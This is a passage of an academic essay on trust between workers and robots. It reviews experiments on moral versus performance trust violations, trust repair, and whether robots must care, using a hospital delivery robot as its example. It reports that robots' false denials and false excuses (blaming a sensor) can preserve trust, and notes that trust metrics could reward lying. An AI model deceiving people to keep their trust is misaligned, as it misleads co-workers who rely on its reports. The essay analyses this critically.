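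Ratings for the "reliable" and "capable" items rose and fell together, as did those for the "sincere" and "ethical" items. Ullman and Malle analysed the changes statistically and found two underlying dimensions. One contained all eight performance items and accounted for 35.2% of the variation, and the other contained all eight moral items and accounted for 29.4%. So people distinguish the two kinds of trust, though not sharply, because news about one aspect of the robot often changed their ratings of the others.

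Some participants read that the robot did not communicate the real reason for its choices, and this hardly changed their ratings. That is surprising if honesty is central to trust in robots, but the participants may have thought that the robot said nothing, rather than that it lied.

The questionnaire has other weaknesses. Its developers tested it by giving people descriptions of robots, and *Towards a Participatory and Social Justice-Oriented Measure of Human-Robot Trust* warns that it may not work reliably when people deal with an actual robot. Malle and Ullman (2023), in *Measuring Human-Robot Trust with the MDMT (Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust)*, agree that it needs further validation. Ullman and Malle also treated "does not fit" as a missing answer, so the sincerity score leaves out people who chose that option because they think no machine can be sincere.

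### Finding nothing or keeping the coins

In *Moral-Trust Violation vs Performance-Trust Violation by a Robot* (2021), Khavas, Perkins and colleagues planned to compare a robot's performance failure with a moral failure of equal magnitude. They published the resulting online experiment, with 100 participants, in 2024. Each participant played a game in which they and a robot teammate searched for gold coins. After each round, both decided, without knowing the other's choice, whether to add their coins to the team's score or keep them. The robot contributed nothing to the team in either kind of failure, because it either found no coins and added zero to the score (the performance failure) or found coins and kept them (the moral failure).

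Players lost more trust in the selfish robot, which kept its coins, than in the unsuccessful one. Nagy (2023), in *Trust in human-robot collaboration*, reports further results from a manuscript by the same group, which found that the selfish robot damaged moral trust more, while the unsuccessful one damaged performance trust more. Fewer people kept sharing coins with the selfish robot, and they hesitated longer before deciding.

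Nagy then repeated part of the experiment. Players had seven rounds of 30 seconds with a robot called Pepper, which shared its coins in the first three rounds and behaved badly in the last four. For the 51 players to whom Pepper offered no apology or explanation, the average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7 were:

| | Found nothing | Kept its coins | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall trust | 3.81 | 3.62 | 0.590 |
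| Competent | 3.90 | 5.05 | 0.004 |
| Reliable | 3.61 | 3.26 | 0.295 |
| Ethical | 4.00 | 3.10 | 0.018 |
| Transparent | 3.87 | 3.26 | 0.043 |
| Benevolent | 3.70 | 2.91 | 0.017 |
| Honesty in the last round | 5.14 | 2.54 | below 0.001 |

Overall trust didn't differ significantly, which contradicts the original experiment. Players thought the selfish robot more competent but less ethical, and these differences partly cancelled out in the overall score. Whether a moral failure "hurts trust more" therefore depends on how heavily each kind of trust is weighted in the questionnaire. A ward manager would learn more from the separate scores than from the total.

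Nagy also reports no significant difference in whether players shared their own coins, but in the last round 5 of the 23 players with the unsuccessful robot kept their coins, compared with 17 of the 28 with the selfish one. The test compared two lists of seven percentages, one for each round, so it included the rounds before Pepper had done anything wrong. A direct comparison of the last round gives a p-value of about 0.01. In Nagy's full experiment, which had 217 players and also included those who received messages from the robot, the difference in sharing was significant (p < 0.001).

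Players may have stopped sharing to protect themselves rather than because they disapproved. The team apparently scored only if both partners shared, so players wasted their coins by sharing with the selfish robot but not with the unsuccessful one. The result still fits Kuipers's prediction that people stop cooperating with a partner that exploits them, but it doesn't show that the players were morally offended.

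Partial eta squared (η²) measures the size of an effect as the share of variation, from 0 to 1, that one factor accounts for after allowing for the others. In the full experiment, whether the robot failed or was selfish had a large effect on moral trust (η² = 0.24) and a smaller one on people's willingness to work with it again (0.09). It had no significant effect on performance trust (0.01), although one robot had found plenty of coins and the other none.

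Nagy suggests that people may see a robot that treats its partner badly as performing poorly as a teammate. Answers to a simpler question after each round support this. Among the 51 players who got no message, those whose robot had just found four coins and kept them rated its performance 4.31 on average, while those whose robot had found none rated it 5.45. If co-workers judge performance this way, a manufacturer can't earn even their performance trust just by making the robot technically skilled.

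*Trust regulation in Social Robotics* (2023) reports a broadly similar result from a small experiment with a physical robot. An operator secretly controlled a humanoid about 32 centimetres tall that violated people's trust and then tried to repair it. Moral trust fell significantly after the violation (p = 0.003), but the fall in performance trust was not significant (p = 0.07). The researchers had to discard 10 of their 24 participants because of technical problems, and with only 14 left, the experiment could easily have missed a real drop in performance trust.

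### When people can see the failure

Alarcon (2021), in *Automation Biases in Human-Robot Trust Interactions*, reports a series of experiments at the US Air Force Research Laboratory that had the opposite result. In all, 953 people took part online and 204 in person, though not every version included every kind of offence.

Each participant played a banker who lent money to a "runner", either a human or a robot. The runner collected boxes in a virtual maze and sent some money back. It behaved well in a practice round and the first two real ones. In the third and fourth rounds, it returned only half of the loan, for one of three reasons:

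- It lacked ability. It ran into buildings and searched places where there were no boxes.
- It lacked integrity. It collected as many boxes as before but broke its promise and kept most of the money.
- It lacked benevolence. It mainly collected red boxes, whose earnings it couldn't share, instead of blue and white ones, whose earnings it could.

The banker lost the same proportion of the loan each time, and the money was real. Failures of ability damaged perceived trustworthiness much more than the other two kinds of failure did. Robots also lost more perceived trustworthiness than humans did for some kinds of failure.

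One plausible reason for the conflict with the coin experiments is that people react most strongly to whichever failure is most obvious. Alarcon's bankers watched the runner's mistakes from above but couldn't see how much it had earned. When it did well in the maze and sent back little, they had good reason to suspect it of cheating but couldn't check. In the coin game, the screen showed players that the robot had kept its coins, but they never saw it search. *Evaluation of Performance-Trust vs Moral-Trust Violation in 3D Environment* (2022), which describes related games, recognises this limitation and proposes putting the robot in the players' view.

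The robots' later behaviour also differed. Alarcon's runner returned to good behaviour in the fifth round, while Nagy's Pepper kept misbehaving until the end. Participants may forgive a single lapse more easily than repeated ones.

In a hospital, incompetence is usually easier to see than dishonesty. Staff notice when the delivery robot hits a door frame, but they can't tell that it gave the pharmacist a false account of the crushed package unless somebody checks its records. Their everyday trust in the robot could therefore depend mostly on its competence, even if they would be much angrier about a lie once they discovered it.

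### One explosion, two explanations

Kox, Hennekens and colleagues argue in *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice* that earlier experiments on robots' greed for coins may reveal little about robot co-workers, because robots rarely have a use for coins. They propose a more realistic offence, in which a robot puts its partner at risk to finish a job on time.

In one experiment, 44 students in the Netherlands played scouts in a computer game that simulated military missions. Half followed a virtual soldier and half a virtual four-legged robot, which was supposed to detect explosives and lead them safely. Early in each mission, the partner reported that they had avoided an explosive. Later, something exploded a few metres ahead. The explosion didn't hurt the participant but was meant to startle them and damage their trust.

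The partner then said either that it had failed to advise the participant correctly because its sensor was too weak, or that it had chosen the quickest route because they were losing time. Both times, it acknowledged that it had exposed the participant to danger. Each participant played two missions and heard a different explanation in each. Half heard the sensor explanation first.

The participants rated their partner's ability, benevolence (whether it acts in their interest) and integrity (whether it keeps to acceptable principles, such as honesty) from 1 to 5. These are the averages for the human and robot partners combined:

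| Explanation | Quality | Before the explosion | After the explosion | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error | Ability | 4.0 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| Error | Benevolence | 3.8 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| Error | Integrity | 3.9 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| Choice | Ability | 4.2 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| Choice | Benevolence | 4.0 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Choice | Integrity | 4.1 | 3.1 | 3.2 |

The explosion damaged trust almost equally in both missions, as expected, since participants didn't yet know the reason for it. Ratings of benevolence and integrity recovered almost completely after the error explanation, but after the choice explanation benevolence fell further and integrity stayed about the same. The ratings of the three qualities changed differently over time depending on the explanation, a statistically significant and fairly strong effect (η² = 0.173).

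Since the event was the same, people were responding to what they learned about their partner's priorities. The man at the handrail could react the same way to a delivery robot that rolled past him. The robot could explain the same outcome by saying "I didn't detect you" or "I detected you, but my delivery was late," but only from the second would he learn that it ranked his safety below its schedule.

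The partner's choice wasn't obviously wrong, however, because it served the participants' orders to inspect the area as thoroughly and quickly as possible. The result suggests that people can lose moral trust in a robot that makes a defensible trade-off if they bear the risk themselves.

The wording could also explain part of the difference. The partner admitted a failure when it gave the error explanation but defended its decision when it gave the other. Kox and colleagues recognise that the admission may have worked like an apology. A third version, in which the partner apologised for its choice, would have helped to separate the effect of regret from that of intention.

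Human and robot partners received almost the same ratings overall (η² = 0.001), which conflicts with Alarcon's finding that robots sometimes lose more trust. With only 22 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest difference. Both partners were also on-screen characters controlled by a researcher in the next room. Kox and colleagues think that physical robots and real human partners might have produced a larger difference.

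It is also unclear whether the loss of trust would have changed anyone's behaviour. Participants liked the partner less if it had chosen to expose them to danger (η² = 0.347), but they weren't significantly less willing to take it on another mission. A later experiment, *Red or Blue Door* (2024), tried to measure behaviour directly by having 75 people search a virtual maze with an autonomous drone whose advice they could follow or ignore. So few followed the advice that the researchers couldn't carry out their planned analysis.

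### Apologies and compensation

Researchers have tried several ways for a robot to regain people's trust, with mixed results. Sebo, Krishnamurthi and Scassellati (2019), in *I Don't Believe You*, studied a robot that broke a promise to a person in a competitive game and then tried to repair the trust. In a review of such work, Kox and colleagues note that some experiments favour denying a breach of integrity and apologising for a lack of ability, while others favour the reverse.

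Nagy's full experiment compared five responses. After each bad round, Pepper apologised, denied responsibility, explained itself, offered compensation or said nothing. At the end, players rated from 1 to 7 how willing they were to work with it again:

| Pepper's response | Found nothing | Kept its coins |
|---|---|---|
| Apology | 3.43 | 1.77 |
| Denial | 3.71 | 3.07 |
| Explanation | 2.92 | 2.64 |
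| Compensation | 5.05 | 2.84 |
| Silence | 4.00 | 2.62 |

In the ratings of willingness, the thesis reports that compensation did significantly better than an apology, but it reports no other significant difference between responses, including between compensation and silence. The responses also had no significant effect on whether players shared their coins. These results support a narrower claim than the published version, *A Robot Should Compensate for Its Mistakes* (2025), which concludes that compensation was the most effective remedy.

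Apologies did so badly partly because Pepper repeated its offence in the next round. By the end, it had apologised four times without changing its behaviour, and players rated it less honest on average than a robot that had said nothing (2.77 against 3.99). The experiment shows that empty apologies can backfire, but not what a hospital robot would gain by apologising for the crushed package and then closing its drawers before it sets off.

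Pepper's denials were plainly false whenever the screen showed that it had kept its coins. Players still rated their willingness to work with it slightly higher after a denial than after an explanation, in which it might admit that it wanted the coins for itself. Each group had only 14 people, so the gap could easily be chance, but the false denials didn't lead to the much lower ratings that one might expect.

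An explanation may do better when the robot has a good reason for what it did. *The Power of Justifications to Repair Human-Robot Trust, Even Under Moral Disagreement* starts from cases in which a robot can keep one norm only by breaking another. Some people will disapprove whichever norm it keeps. As the title indicates, a justification can help restore their trust even if they still disagree with the decision. This would be useful in the example of the antibiotic and the linen, since the hospital robot has to disappoint either a nurse or the stores manager.

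### Teams with an unethical member

People at work usually deal with a robot as part of a group. *Towards Ethical AI* (Schelble, Lopez and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which 40 teams, each with two participants and an autonomous teammate, carried out three missions in a simulated environment. During each mission, the autonomous teammate took an ethical or an unethical action and followed it with an apology or a denial.

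Participants with an unethical teammate trusted it significantly less, and they also trusted the team as a whole less. Neither apologies nor denials effectively restored that trust. Yet teams with an unethical member scored no worse, and the unethical teammates had shorter times.

This is evidence against one premise of the argument from trust, that people cooperate with a self-directed machine only if they trust it. The participants kept working and scored as highly as the others. But they had signed up for three missions and had little reason to walk out. A nurse who distrusts a delivery robot, by contrast, has months to find other ways of getting medicines to the ward.

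Schelble, Lancaster and colleagues (2023) ran a similar experiment in *The Effect of AI Teammate Ethicality on Trust Outcomes and Individual Performance*. Each team had two humans and one AI, played by a confederate of the researchers. The AI's unethical actions affected nearly every measure of trust in it, but by the third mission trust had returned to its level in the first. They also made participants less fearful and suspicious of their human teammate.

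The recovery of trust in the 2023 experiment may be compatible with the failed attempts to repair it in the 2024 one. In the 2023 experiment, the researchers first measured trust after the first mission, when an unethical AI had already misbehaved once. A return to that level would mean that trust recovered from later drops, not that people trusted the unethical AI as much as an ethical one. People may also have got used to its conduct. The 2024 experiment tested whether apologies and denials restore trust, and trust can recover for other reasons.

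Textor and colleagues (2022) ran two further studies. In one, people read about an AI teammate whose recommendations followed or violated ethical principles. In the other, participants discussed a simulated teammate that had acted unethically during a task they had just done with it. Unethical conduct reduced trust, but people in the discussions felt they could still count on the teammate to perform its tasks, which in Baier's terms is relying on it without trusting it.

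The wider literature gives more support to the view that ethics matters. *From testbeds to high-stakes work*, a review of research on teams of humans and AI, describes a drone-operator training scenario in which participants accepted an AI's advice more readily if it followed ethical principles. In simulated military decisions, people trusted the AI less and doubted its judgement when it harmed civilians. The reviewers conclude that participants treated ethical behaviour as a requirement rather than a secondary preference. Many of the examples are military, however, and people have more reason to stop trusting an AI that endangers civilians than a robot that pushes ahead at a lift.

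### What pilots and other workers say

People with professional experience may judge machines differently from students and online volunteers. *The Complex Relationship of AI Ethics and Trust in Human–AI Teaming* reports interviews with 14 US Air Force pilots about autonomous teammates. The pilots saw themselves as parents of a machine that was still developing, and would feel responsible for what it did. Its unethical actions therefore might not reduce their trust at first, but probably would once they thought the machine had matured.

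This could help explain why experiments disagree. Participants who regard a robot as a beginner may blame whoever trained it for its bad conduct, while those who have heard that it is fully autonomous may blame the robot. If so, a hospital robot that ignores a patient in trouble might lose more trust in its fifth year than in its first week. Its makers would be unwise to rely on this leniency for long, and the ignored patient has no reason to be lenient.

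The pilots also said that understanding how a mature machine had reached its decision would help them to trust it again, though they worried that they might not be able to understand it. They would also expect the machine to show that it was improving or planned to improve. Pepper's repeated apologies met neither condition. But the pilots were talking about teammates they might have in future, and people often mispredict how they will react to something they haven't experienced.

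Interviews at three Swedish workplaces, published in 2025, are closer to everyday work. Workers there described how robots affected their workload and their contact with colleagues. A delivery robot that saves a nurse a walk to the pharmacy also takes away her chat with the pharmacist, and she may care more about losing that chat than about the robot's character.

That suggests that the moral failures in the experiments are not what workers notice most about the robots they have now. The effects they described depend largely on how managers organise the work, and a robot with better ethics would have little control over them. It doesn't show that the workers would have tolerated an unethical robot, because people seldom mention the honesty of a machine that has had no chance to lie to them.

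### Short games and long working relationships

None of the experiments followed people who worked beside a physical robot for weeks. Nagy's players spent three and a half minutes searching for coins, and each of Kox and colleagues' missions took about 12 minutes. A porter might meet the hospital robot thousands of times. Over that many meetings, small inconsiderate acts could add up to serious distrust, or people could stop noticing them. Short experiments can't show which would happen.

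Simulated robots also can't hurt anybody. A student who hears an explosion through headphones knows that she is safe, and a coin that a robot keeps is worth little. Physical danger might make people care more about a robot's intentions. Or it might instead make them care most about competence, because a robot with good intentions can still run them over if its brakes are bad.

Most of the results are self-reported. Alarcon cites an experiment by Xie and colleagues in which participants played with two partners that ran the same software. They reported more trust in the partner they believed to be human than in the one they believed to be a robot, but behaved no differently towards the two. Hospital staff could similarly make many complaints about a robot in a survey and still use it as often as before, perhaps because they have no alternative.

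The experiments also varied only what the robot did or what it said about its reasons. They didn't compare a robot that reasons about ethics with one that follows well-chosen rules. A Pepper robot programmed to always share its coins would presumably have kept the players' trust without any moral reasoning. The evidence therefore supports the more modest demand that a robot conform to the norms people care about, but not the claim that it must work out for itself what those norms require.

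### Being trusted and deserving trust

A questionnaire can show that people trust a robot, but not that their trust is justified. In Kox and colleagues' experiment, participants rated their partner's ability at 2.4 after the explosion. When an error explanation then informed them that its sensor was too weak to detect the explosive, their rating rose to 3.0. They trusted their partner more, although nobody had repaired the sensor and the partner was as likely as before to lead them into danger.

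Some participants seem to have blamed the sensor rather than their partner, even when the partner was a robot and the sensor was part of it. Hospital staff could make the same mistake. If the delivery robot told them it had not seen the man at the handrail because its camera was faulty, they might be right to stop suspecting it of indifference, but they should also stop sending it down that corridor until somebody has fixed the camera.

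Kox and colleagues say the aim should be calibrated trust, which matches what the partner can and will do, rather than as much trust as possible. By that standard, the explanation was useful even though it made some participants think their partner less benevolent. They learned that it would put the mission before their safety, and could consider that when deciding whether to follow it again.

The partner that admitted choosing speed over safety ended with a benevolence rating of 2.7, and the one that blamed its sensor ended with 3.8. A robot that had chosen speed could therefore have gained trust by falsely blaming its sensor, and a company that tried only to raise trust scores could conclude that its robots should lie. The participants couldn't check the robot's explanation, and a nurse on a busy ward usually couldn't either.

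## Whether it matters that a robot does not care

Suppose the hospital staff could check everything their delivery robot told them, and had not caught it in a lie in five years. Suppose it had also stopped for every patient in trouble, but cared nothing for the patients, the pharmacist or the truth. Sullins, who accepts merely apparent beliefs in a moral agent, would have few objections to it, while Himma would deny that a robot without consciousness was a moral agent. For the people who work beside the robot, the more practical question is what caring would do for them that good behaviour doesn't.

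### A man who cares about nothing

St Amant, Brewer and Fields (2018), in *Tracing Moral Agency in Robot Behavior*, a technical note from the US Army Research Laboratory, describe a man, John, who acts freely and knows right from wrong but cannot care about anything. They think we would worry about John being among the people and things we care about, even if he had always been a model citizen. Acting sympathetic wouldn't help, because it would matter to us whether he meant it. They therefore reject simulated empathy as a substitute for caring. DeBaets (2014), in *Can a Robot Pursue the Good?*, had been more hopeful, and counted "empathy in action" among the things that could make a machine a moral agent.

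The computer scientist Drew McDermott argues in *What Matters to a Machine?* (2011) that ethical behaviour is extremely hard to automate, because it requires "solving all of AI" and even that might not be enough. He thinks a robot could understand an ethical dilemma without feeling any conflict about it. His model of a dilemma is temptation, in which you know what is right but your own interest, or that of someone you love, pulls you the other way. A porter who has crushed a package and fears for his job is tempted to lie when the pharmacist asks what happened, whereas the delivery robot isn't, because it has no job to lose.

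Anderson and Anderson (2011) reply in *Introduction* that few ethicists would accept this definition. A dilemma is usually a situation in which you don't know which option is right, like the choice between the antibiotic and the linen, and a robot can face one. Freedom from temptation also looks like an advantage, at least to the pharmacist. The philosopher Susan Wolf has argued that someone incapable of cruelty still deserves praise for acting kindly.

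John is still disturbing, probably because we imagine him with ordinary selfish desires and nothing to restrain them. Someone who literally cared about nothing would have no reason to do anything, including hurt people. If a man with selfish desires and no restraint has behaved well for years, we suspect that he was afraid of being caught, and we wonder what he will do when nobody is looking. A robot's good record is instead a result of its design and training. Engineers can test whether it behaves the same way when it is unobserved, although they can't test every situation.

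Caring helps most in untested situations. A nurse who cares about her patients looks for signs of trouble nobody has told her to look for, such as a man shivering in a corridor with an open window. A robot that has learned to stop when people fall may roll past him. Because the robot does not care, its co-workers have reason to doubt that it will behave well in new situations. But they only need it to have a broad and stable tendency to notice when people need something and to act on it. If Semler is right that an agent can respond to moral reasons without phenomenal consciousness, a robot could in principle have that tendency without feeling anything.

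### Which robot to blame

St Amant and colleagues' second objection to John is that nobody can really hold him to account. Punishment might change what he does, but he would be indifferent to it. When a person has done something bad, we usually want them to care about having done it, and a promise not to repeat it isn't enough, even if we believe it.

When a robot does something bad, it isn't even clear whom to hold to account. St Amant and colleagues imagine tracking down a robot that has reportedly done something bad. The robot they find might be an exact copy of the culprit, or the same machine with newer software. Or it might be the right robot, but one that makes its decisions on a distant server farm with information from millions of other computers, so that nobody can say which parts of that system are the culprit.

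The case of the copy raises a problem that philosophers call moral luck. In one of their examples, a driver who regularly rolls through a stop sign injures a child who runs out. Most drivers in the neighbourhood roll through the same sign, and only luck separates them from the one who hit the child, yet we don't blame them all for her injuries. If one of the hospital's six identical delivery robots crushes a package, engineers will sensibly change the software in all six. This makes much better sense as a repair than as a punishment, because a punishment would fall on five robots that crushed nothing but would have done so in the same situation.

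St Amant and colleagues conclude that people should trace responsibility for a robot's behaviour to the humans behind it. Their argument is a convincing reason not to let blame end with the robot. It gives less support to the idea that an uncaring robot is unfit to work beside people, since the pharmacist can complain to the hospital and get the drawers fixed. But they warn that others could exploit an uncaring agent for wrongdoing. For example, the robot might carry stolen morphine without any unease.

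### Psychopaths and appearances

The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh describes robots like John as psychopaths. *Are emotional robots deceptive?* (2012) repeats his warning that robots with only rules and no emotions could be dangerous, and that armed ones would be a great moral threat. He draws on Martha Nussbaum's view that emotions are judgements about what matters to us rather than blind forces. On this view, a nurse's alarm at a patient's grey face is part of how she understands that he is in danger. A robot without emotions would have to reach the same conclusion from rules, which often conflict and can't cover everything.

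Coeckelbergh thinks nobody knows how to establish whether a robot has real feelings, and suggests that future robots could instead learn to produce the appearance of emotion. This may be less of a compromise than it seems, because people judge one another by appearances, as Sullins also argues. In *Virtual moral agency, virtual moral responsibility*, Coeckelbergh (2009) points out that even a court deciding whether a murderer was responsible can't look inside his mind for free will, and has to reconstruct the crime from outward evidence. He calls responsibility that we ascribe on the basis of appearances "virtual", and thinks we can ascribe it to dogs and robots if they seem similar enough to us. But he adds that only virtual blame should follow, not real blame.

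Suppose the delivery robot tells the pharmacist in a sad voice that it is sorry about her package. Critics would call this deceptive, and Coeckelbergh separates three possible charges: that the robot intends to deceive her, that its emotion isn't real, and that it pretends to be a kind of thing it is not. He answers the first by saying that a robot without consciousness can't intend anything. He answers the second by pointing out that people happily watch films in which rabbits talk and have feelings. He would ask whether an emotional response suits the situation rather than whether it is authentic. Even so, he advises designers who want people to trust their robots today to avoid building robots that are likely to be called deceptive.

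The two parts of his view don't fit together well. If emotions matter because they help a nurse notice danger, a robot needs something that does the same, and a sad voice doesn't. Some psychopaths can be dangerous because they imitate feelings so well. A convincing show of concern would leave a rule-following robot just as likely to miss the shivering man, but it would make patients more likely to assume that the robot had noticed him. The comparison with films doesn't remove this worry, because nobody relies on a cartoon character to call for help. An expression of emotion is useful to co-workers when they learn something true from it, as they do from an urgent tone in a page about a fallen patient.

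### How much blame demands

Gogoshin also starts from what people actually do, but relies less on robots seeming to have feelings. Gogoshin argues that, in practice, we require much less of people when we praise or blame them than philosophers usually suppose, so some robots could meet the same requirements.

Gogoshin's example is a man who has promised to help a friend move house but stays at a sports bar to watch the end of a match. When the friend finds out, the friend's resentment stings and makes the man more likely to keep his next promise. He may keep it because promises matter or because he wants to avoid more resentment, and the friend usually can't tell which. People tend to ask about motives only after somebody has behaved badly, so a man who helps a stranger to impress bystanders gets the same thanks as one who wants to help. When people do ask, the answers are unreliable because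 we often invent reasons for our actions afterwards.

Gogoshin concludes that these practices mainly reflect and encourage good behaviour, whatever its motive. To be responsible in the sense they require, one need only be able to behave reliably according to moral norms. A robot that can do this would therefore be responsible and could belong to the moral community. This fits a minimal idea of morality, which Gogoshin takes from the philosopher P. F. Strawson, as the rules that people must generally observe for a society to exist. Acting *because* something is right is a higher achievement, which Gogoshin calls moral autonomy. The robots in question don't have it, but many people who count as responsible may not have much of it either.

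The argument depends on engineers being able to make a robot follow moral norms reliably, and Gogoshin leaves it to others to find out whether they can. Gogoshin may also underestimate how much people care about motives. In the experiment with the explosion, participants judged a partner that had chosen speed over their safety more harshly than one that blamed a weak sensor. Gogoshin could answer that an explanation is itself behaviour, and that it told the participants what their partner was likely to do next. This answer is reasonable if the participants wanted to avoid another explosion, but less convincing if they resented what their partner had already done to them.

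Gogoshin admits that robots can't do everything we want from those we blame. A robot can't feel guilty, and forgiving it would make little sense. People who blame it may find themselves in a "blame vacuum", with nobody who can respond as they want, or they may make the robot a scapegoat for human mistakes. Gogoshin points out that we face a similar problem with some people, such as those struggling with addiction or severe mental illness, and proposes institutions that make amends on behalf of anyone who can't. The hospital could make amends for the crushed package by paying for the medicine, correcting the robot and telling the pharmacist what it had changed. St Amant and colleagues could accept all of this and would object only to calling the robot responsible.

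### What makes a good colleague

In *Can a Robot Be a Good Colleague?*, Nyholm and Smids (2020) consider a standard that requires more than responsibility, that of being a good colleague. Good colleagues help make work meaningful, and some people already treat robots as colleagues. Soldiers, for example, have given military funerals and medals of honour to robots destroyed in action. Nyholm and Smids ask whether such people are mistaken, and argue that robots can meet many of the criteria for a good colleague through their behaviour alone.

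Pär Segerdahl gives their criteria in his own words on The Ethics Blog, noting that Nyholm and Smids don't intend the list to be complete. The delivery robot would meet some of them easily:

| A good colleague | The delivery robot |
|---|---|
| Works well with others to achieve goals | It can, if its ranking of errands serves the patients |
| Chats and helps to keep work pleasant | It can greet people, and a language model could let it chat |
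| Treats others with respect and doesn't bully them | It gives way at the lift and never shouts |
| Gives support when others need it | It fetches supplies and pages a nurse |
| Learns and develops with others | It improves only if its makers let it learn or update it |
| Is consistently at work and reliable | Probably its greatest strength |
| Adapts to how others are doing and shares their values at work | It can keep quiet on a busy ward, but may not value anything |
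| May socialise a little | Hardly |

Sharing values is the hardest criterion for a robot to meet. Good design is enough if sharing the staff's values only means acting in line with them. But if it means holding those values, the robot needs an inner life, which Nyholm and Smids hoped not to require.

They defend their focus on behaviour by comparing colleagues with friends and lovers, whose inner lives matter more to us. *Are friends electric?* describes how the philosopher John Danaher uses Aristotle's distinction between three kinds of friend. A utility friend helps you to get something, a pleasure friend is fun to be with, and a virtue friend wishes you well for your own sake, as you do them. We expect this goodwill from a close friend, but a colleague can apparently do a good job without it. Segerdahl describes a grocery manager whose job advert asked for staff who "like people", in quotation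 marks. The manager wanted friendly behaviour and didn't much mind what the staff felt. Segerdahl worries that people will get so used to such façades that they forget the friendliness may not be sincere.

But a colleague's inner life matters too. Suppose a nurse discovers that the porter who has chatted pleasantly with her for ten years has always despised her. She would feel that she had lost something, even though he never let it affect his work.

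### Goods that robots can't fully provide

Bieber and Unruh (2025), in *The Potential and Limitations of Artificial Colleagues*, try to say what she has lost. They argue that relationships between colleagues can provide six goods for the people in them and two for society. Two of the six, solidarity and recognition, come from Betzler and Löschke (2021), in *Collegial Relationships*.

| Good | How human colleagues provide it | How far an artificial colleague can |
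|---|---|---|
| Solidarity | They put their own aims aside to help each other | It helps, but has no aims of its own to put aside |
| Recognition | They know from experience how hard the work is | It can praise good work, but has never found the work hard in the same way |
| Emotional support | They listen and commiserate out of attachment to a particular person | It can only simulate the attachment |
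| Appreciation | They value each other as individuals, not just for their roles | It can only simulate this too |
| Shared experience | They go through the ups and downs of a project together | It has no ups and downs |
| Shared achievement | They accomplish something difficult together | Often it can, though it may make teamwork too easy to be much of an achievement |
| Empowerment | They practise skills that citizens need, such as compromise | It can train people in these skills, but isn't an equal to practise them with |
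| Social cohesion | They get to know people from other backgrounds | It can teach people to get along, but doesn't itself connect them |

Bieber and Unruh base their view on three things they think artificial colleagues lack: an inner life, equal moral and political standing, and a robust form of autonomy that would let them decide to quit or change careers. A robot without personal projects, for instance, sacrifices nothing when it stops to help. They compare a simulated friendship to *The Truman Show*, a film about a man whose friends turn out to be actors. He has good reason to be upset even if the actors played their parts perfectly. They add that sniffer dogs may do better than robots in this respect, because a dog's experience of life is at least somewhat like ours.

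Nyholm has since conceded that robots can't show solidarity, and he wrote in 2024 that they could be good colleagues "to a certain degree", perhaps a very limited one. Bieber and Unruh find that compatible with their argument, but they stress that the limits on artificial colleagues are built in, whereas human colleagues differ in how supportive they happen to be.

A more advanced robot might have an inner life. Bieber and Unruh expect that this inner life would be very different from ours, for example if one mind controlled several bodies at once, so sharing experiences with the robot would still be difficult. A robot with feelings would also raise a moral problem. In *Human preferences for cognitive and emotional capabilities in robots*, seven participants expressed sympathy for robots that could have feelings, and one compared owning such a robot to owning a slave. If the hospital replaced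 its delivery robot with one that cared about the patients, it might have to consider whether it would be right to make that robot work nights without pay.

The goods in the table are real, but many human colleagues don't provide them either. Bieber and Unruh acknowledge that colleagues can be biased and bully each other. A porter whose team makes fun of his accent might be glad to spend his shift with a machine. He would escape the mockery but still wouldn't have a colleague who took his side.

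### Two reports of a crushed package

Suppose a porter and the delivery robot each crush a package, and each tells the pharmacist exactly what happened. The porter values honesty and admits the damage although he is afraid of losing his job. The robot follows a rule to report what its sensors recorded. The two reports are equally useful to the pharmacist, who has to throw away the broken vials, order more and warn the ward about the delay. The robot's report may even be better, because it can include the exact time and a picture.

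The porter's honesty might help her by giving her information she doesn't think to ask for. Since he wants her to know the truth, he may mention that the drawer had been open all morning and that the vaccines beside the package have probably got warm. A robot that only answers her question would leave this out. Its designers could add a rule about open drawers and chilled medicines, or help the robot understand a pharmacist's work well enough to tell what she would want to know. Somebody would need to have thought about what honesty is for to do either, even though the robot itself need not value it.

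The porter and the robot might also stop reporting breakages for different reasons. The porter has told the truth when he could have lost his job for it, so the pharmacist has some evidence that he will do so again. The robot took no such risk, and a manager who wanted fewer breakages on record could have its reporting rule removed overnight. The robot would then start leaving breakages out, whereas the porter might refuse an order to lie. This vulnerability is probably the best practical argument for wanting a robot to value honesty. But the hospital could get much of the same protection by keeping the records where the manager can't alter them and letting the pharmacist read them.

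Caring can make a report less honest, too. A porter who likes the nurse who left the drawer open may omit her name from the report. Solidarity between colleagues is valuable partly because they protect each other, but they sometimes do this by hiding the truth.

The porter does give the pharmacist something the robot can't. He put her needs ahead of his fear, and she may thank him for it, think better of him and do him a favour one day. That matters to their relationship, but it doesn't help her decide what to do about the vials. To be safe and informed, co-workers need a robot that acts well, keeps acting well when circumstances change, and lets them find out if it stops. The value of a relationship also depends on why the other party acts well. Bieber and Unruh have the better argument on that point, though they don't deny that AI systems could be great team members or co-workers.

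That last distinction has some support in ordinary language. Betzler and Löschke define colleagues as people who share at least two of three things: the kind of work they do, an institution or purpose, and a level of responsibility. They think "colleague," unlike "co-worker," also implies roughly equal status and special reasons to treat each other well. The delivery robot does much of a porter's work in the same hospital, so it might count as the porter's colleague by this definition, but it can hardly have equal status. Workers may not want it to be their equal, judging by the title of an interview study, *Workers expect basic social skills but limited autonomy from future robots*.

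### When robots come between colleagues

If a robot can't provide most of the goods of collegial relationships, it matters whether it leaves people enough time to provide them for each other. *Unintended Impacts of Collaborative Robots on Social Relations at Work* reports interviews in Sweden with workers from a mechanical workshop, a university laboratory and amusement park restaurants. The robots reduced physical strain, and at first they created enthusiasm and chances to learn. But over time, work became more intense and people had fewer opportunities for spontaneous contact.

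Bieber and Unruh describe two further ways in which artificial colleagues could damage relationships between people. Managers could use them to watch the staff, who might then stop taking breaks to chat and stop complaining to each other about their working conditions. Perfectly virtuous robots could also make human colleagues seem moody and tiresome in comparison.

They propose that policymakers give strict priority to human relationships when judging how a policy affects relationships at work. More contact with friendly robots could then never make up for less contact between people. A hospital could still use robots and weigh lost conversations against faster deliveries or fewer back injuries. But it couldn't justify the loss by saying that the robot is good company.

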